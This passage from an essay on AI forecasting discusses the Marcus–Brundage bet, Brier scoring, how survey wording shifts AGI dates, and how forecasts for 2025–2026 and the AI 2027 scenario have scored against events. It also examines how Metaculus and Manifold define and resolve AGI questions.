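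On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, limited each task to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and agreed to choose a panel of judges together.

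An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two more need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing long programs without bugs. The hardest four are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discoveries, and translate published proofs into a form that software can check. Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least two of the hardest four. Translating proofs looks the most achievable, and the pair later set a definite test for it, which requires 20 successes on 20 papers. Even if AI passes that test and does all six easier tasks, he still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery.

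The wager may depend on how the judges interpret a word like "caliber". They could decide that solving the Navier–Stokes problem was a Nobel-caliber discovery, or that it was not paradigm-shifting because mathematicians learned so little from it. The task must also be done with "little or no human involvement", which probably rules out the Riemann proof.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. As a plain bet, this is worth taking for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus could sensibly accept it even if he expected to lose, so the odds are much better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. The actual stakes are lower because each man has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins.

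Soon after the bet was announced, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). *2025 in AI predictions* also records a shorter-term forecast by Marcus that anyone can check, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet itself has a little over a year to run.

### "Not yet" and "by 2030"

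If a machine has a 5 per cent chance each year of achieving some feat, a sceptic who says "not this year" every January will be right 19 times, on average, before being wrong. An enthusiast who says "this year" each time will be wrong on all those occasions, although both have the same information. A long run of correct "not this year" predictions is therefore weak evidence of insight.

The advantage depends on whether the claim has a date.

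| Claim | What would prove it wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| A machine will do it some day | Nothing | Never |
| A machine will do it by 2030 | No machine has done it | The end of 2030 |
| No machine will do it before 2030 | A machine does it | Any day until 2030 |
| No machine will ever do it | A machine does it | Any day |

A sceptic's prediction that AI won't do something by a given date is easier to defend than an optimist's prediction that it will, as long as progress is slow, because the sceptic is right if nothing happens. The optimist's prediction is the safer one if neither gives a date.

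Optimists need vagueness when a deadline passes without the promised machine, and sceptics need it when a machine seems to have done what they doubted. For most of the period since 1950, optimists needed it more. They still do with household robots and Tesla's cars, but in mathematics during 2026 the sceptics had to explain what they had meant. Sceptics find it harder to recover, because an optimist who misses a date can still turn out to be right about the event, as Simon and Newell did about chess, while a sceptic who said a machine would never do something can only argue, once one has done it, that it didn't count.

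## What happened when forecasts were made precise

Optimists and sceptics can both defend a failed prediction if they worded it loosely. Some forecasters have given up that option by writing resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding later whether a forecast came true. A stranger can score a forecast only if it specifies an event, a date, a probability, a source that will show what happened, and a judge for doubtful cases.

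### Scoring one forecast

Todd, who reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts in October 2026, had made one about mathematics himself. He gave a 7 per cent chance that by December 2027 AI would solve an open problem of the same rank as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026. The usual way to score such a forecast is a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

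Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Todd's forecast scores (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.865. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

A single bad Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because the scores measure skill only over many forecasts. Someone who gives 7 per cent to each of a hundred events, seven of which happen, scores 0.865 on those seven and about 0.005 on the other 93. The average is 0.065, far better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50 per cent.

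The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is p but announces q, the score they should expect is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Forecasters who believe an event has probability p but announce q should expect a Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. They can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who privately thinks a machine has a 10 per cent chance of arriving but announces 90 per cent should expect to score 0.73 instead of 0.09. This kind of exaggeration often helps a forecaster's reputation, but a Brier score is averaged over every forecast, including the ones people forget.

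The choice of judge can turn a good score into a bad one. Suppose the question had counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had awarded its Millennium Prize. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a proof from September 2026 can't win before September 2028. The problem would still count as unsolved in December 2027, and Todd's 7 per cent would score an excellent 0.005. If the question accepts a computer-checked proof, he scores 0.865.

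### How wording moves the date

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

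In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were too large for chance to explain it. Those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate.

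*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rightly uses this gap to show that framing matters. But it defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the same name for a much easier milestone. It would make the gap look sensible, because AI should be able to do most jobs adequately long before it can do all of them better than anyone. The gap is hard to explain except as an effect of wording under the definition that AI Impacts used.

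People who quote only the date of 2047 therefore leave out half the evidence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 survey, combining the answers to both questions. On this analysis, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. At least a quarter of the experts put the chance for 2048 at 1 per cent or less.

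The 2023 dates are no longer current. In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered the latest published edition of the AI Impacts survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Readers still need to know which question produced any single date from these surveys.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The survey used nearly the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, and half the respondents expected it by 2030. But the organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X about AI progress, which attract people who expect a lot of it.

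Definitions matter proportionally more when the expected date is close. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". A much earlier milestone, which she calls adequacy, is when machines could make any progress at all without people. Two forecasters could agree on what will happen in each year of the next decade and still give different dates for "automated AI research" if one meant adequacy and the other meant full automation.

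### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers it collected between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

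- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies most of what other definitions of AGI leave open, including which people to compare the machine with and how much it may cost. It is also very strict, because a single office job that machines do badly would mean that AGI had not been reached.

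The institute first asked how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median answer among both experts and superforecasters was 80 per cent. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it did so before then. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are easy to misread as the years by which they thought AGI more likely than not. Someone who gave both median expert answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional chance reached 75 per cent in 2065, which makes 60 per cent overall, so the chance would reach 50 per cent between those two years, probably in the late 2050s.

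Although the organisation specialises in precise questions, it has ended up with two versions of the AGI question. In a footnote to the same article, the question is when a system on the market will first outperform the best human at "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than 90 per cent of them in every occupation.

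AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. This avoids a narrow test that a machine could pass without being very capable. But panellists then have to forecast what their colleagues will say as well as what machines will do, and the two are easy to confuse. If everyone is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will vote that AGI exists, the chance of a majority is close to zero, but a careless reader might report a 23 per cent chance of AGI. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found a similar error in how it had presented a question about other people's judgement.

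The panel has raised its expectations of AI. The institute asked it twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale is useful for tracking opinion, but the forecasts would be hard to score in 2040 because people will disagree about whether AI has mattered more than electricity.

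### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

Todd reviewed his own forecasts and those of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. Nearly all of them had expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
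| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by early May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
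| Open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath and programming forecasts were higher than most. The forecast for METR's measure failed even faster than the table suggests. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still predicted 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

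Revenue was the only measure Todd thought he might have been too optimistic about. His median forecast for all the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's survey is a useful check on Todd because its questions and forecasts were fixed a year before anyone knew the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

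| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
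| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This record is more mixed than Todd's. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. So people who already expected fast progress did not badly underestimate the models in 2025, but they did underestimate how much customers would pay for them and overestimate how much the public would worry.

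Only a small part of the error on revenue came from the survey question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The lower figure included a number for OpenAI that was four months old. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times.

Some of the survey's questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, so the forecasts can be given Brier scores. The median forecaster gave 60 per cent for computer security, 65 per cent for the ability to act independently, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions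 are far too few to judge anyone by, but they show how one confident miss can offset two reasonable successes. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its ratings.

An older tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, supports Todd better. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Together with Todd's review, this suggests that the best general forecasters have underestimated AI progress for several years, probably because they assume rapid change is rare, which serves them well when forecasting politics.

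Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one. That was a reasonable hedge, even though the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. He writes that, under steady progress, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12.

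The misses are less independent than they look in a list, because the same few models account for all the test results and most of the revenue. One unexpectedly good year therefore makes many forecasts wrong in the same direction. Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later.

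### The pace of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project filled its *AI 2027* scenario with dated numbers so that it could later measure how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities predicted for 2025 had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

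The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. The authors grouped similar predictions and then averaged the groups. If they had averaged the fifteen predictions individually, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, mainly because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Grouping was reasonable, since computing power matters less to their argument than what the models can do. The pace on METR's measure was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the prediction, depending on whether it is compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error, or with a corrected version.

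By October, Todd estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's overall pace, citing the August update by Lifland and colleagues. At that rate, the world *AI 2027* describes for the start of 2027 would arrive between about March and October 2027. Few other forecasts of such an extreme outcome have stayed so close for so long. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, which was one reason they moved their forecast dates sharply earlier.

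But some predictions have fallen behind. A central version of the model behind *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete programming tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours, a twentieth of that length, was on track. METR's measure becomes less reliable for very long tasks, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, an average pace of 70 to 90 per cent can hide large differences between individual predictions, and nobody can yet grade the scenario's most dramatic predictions, which are about 2027.

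### Choosing what to grade

Todd's list consists mostly of test scores and revenue, which have risen quickly. He also points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The cautious forecasts were right about the effects that most people would notice.

Test scores can rise much faster than usefulness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that test designers often choose questions that separate new models from old ones, rather than models from people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues instead gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the models as they would a coworker. The best models earned about 65 per cent of the available marks, far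 below the 94 per cent on FrontierMath. This is still consistent with the finding that people underestimated AI, because a model that scored this well on real work would have astonished most forecasters in 2022.

People who grade different predictions reach quite different conclusions about the same period. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the "loudest" claims, had settled five. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk's date was wrong by more than a small margin, so Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic doesn't hold for all of them. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Several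 were predictions that AI would remain unreliable, and he judged for himself whether it had.

All these tallies could be accurate, since famous predictions tend to be bold and "not this year" is usually a safe answer. A fair comparison would require giving optimists and sceptics the same questions and scoring their probabilities, as in the surveys.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them in the next edition. The report says that each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and that the wording never changes afterwards. It grades its own predictions but gives a reason for every verdict. It graded two of the predictions it made in 2025 as hits, five as partial successes and three as misses. A partial success had the right direction but failed a specific condition.

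The score depends heavily on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts each of the year's five as half, which gives 45 per cent. Counting them as failures would give 20 per cent, and counting them as full successes would give 70. No earlier edition had more than two partial successes. One of the five was the prediction that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order aimed at state laws, but the Court made no such ruling, so half of the prediction failed. One of the full successes was also scored leniently. The prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and the report counted Kimi K3's first place on a ranking for web development only.

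The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions more strictly in the past. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a commentary on the previous edition, calls that year's score of five out of ten "tough but fair" and suggests the report could have got away with claiming seven.

They gave no probabilities for their predictions, which makes the record hard to interpret. They argue that many of the events were unlikely, so nobody should compare their results with a coin toss. They may be right. If they thought each event had a 20 per cent chance, two hits out of ten is what they should have expected, but if they thought each had an 80 per cent chance, it is a terrible result.

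Eight of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition describe events that anyone could at least look for, such as Visa or Mastercard writing a rule about who pays when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI or say whether AGI must exist by then or only be announced, so it breaks the edition's own rule on the prediction where that rule mattered most. If the next edition appears before the end of 2027, as the last one appeared before the end of 2026, it will also have to grade a prediction about a year that isn't over.

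### Metaculus's AGI questions

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, shows what happens when somebody defines AGI in detail. In its best-known questions, users forecast when a "weakly general" AI and a "general" AI will exist. News articles and company presentations often quote the resulting dates as forecasts of AGI, but the users are forecasting when an AI will pass a list of tests. The list for the weaker version follows.

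| Requirement | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest last took place in 2019 |
| Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, in a standard test | Models may have read the published answers |
| Beat 75 per cent of students at SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Companies seldom reveal their training text |
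| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Developers of language models have little reason to try |
| Do all of this with one system | People count successes by different systems |

A machine could be much more capable than was imagined when this list was written and still fail it. Models that prove new theorems were surely trained on more than ten SAT exams, so they fail the school mathematics requirement if it is read literally. A judge in the Turing test could also identify the machine by asking for something that the company's rules forbid and seeing it refuse.

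A system could also meet every requirement on the list without being general. Someone might train an ordinary language model specifically on the exam, the pronouns and the game, and it might be no better at anything else, and perhaps worse. Simon and Newell's precise forecast about chess had the same weakness.

Readers outside Metaculus tend to count more loosely than its rules allow. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a February post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, saying that AI had met all the requirements except the Atari game. But GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the exam, and the question requires one system to do everything. The count therefore doesn't show that any single model had met three requirements. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median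 forecast on Metaculus had once been 18 October 2025. One person on Manifold bet against that happening by the end of 2025 purely because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. That may well have been a good bet, but it was hardly a forecast of how capable AI would be.

The question about "general" AI has harder requirements. In the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the machine has to pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and sound, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to expose it. It also needs the robotic skills to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A single successful demonstration is enough, but even with criteria this detailed, Metaculus's administrators still have to judge whether the test was well designed.

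On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* showed a 76 per cent chance that it was, though only seven people had traded, so the figure is worth little. The market's creator will settle it by looking at the machine that meets Metaculus's criteria and deciding whether they feel comfortable calling it AGI. The test of whether a precise definition captured what people meant therefore relies on an undefined one.

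A named judge can also disappear. The creator of a series of Manifold markets about AGI deleted their account, and moderators had to work out what the questions had meant. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* records that they considered two definitions, one based on an extreme Turing test and one on a machine that could replace a remote worker. The moderator who collected the arguments disclosed a large bet against AGI coming soon, and leaned towards the definition that seemed easier to meet to avoid suspicion of bias. This was honourable, but it's a poor way to choose a definition, because earlier bettors may have had the other one in mind.

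A precise forecast can still inform someone who cares about something else, but they have to add their own estimates. Suppose Metaculus gives a 60 per cent chance that a machine will meet its criteria by some date. A reader thinks that 70 per cent of such machines would be able to do most office work, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a machine able to do so even if the criteria go unmet. The reader's chance of such a machine is then:

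0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

Nobody can check the 70 and 10 per cent against past cases, so part of the uncertainty has moved from the forecast to its interpretation. That is still an improvement, because two people who disagree can now see whether they disagree about the machine or about what it would mean. Someone mainly interested in jobs would do better to forecast employment directly, because official statistics would show whether the forecast was right and no one would have to decide whether a machine that struggles with *Montezuma's Revenge* is intelligent.
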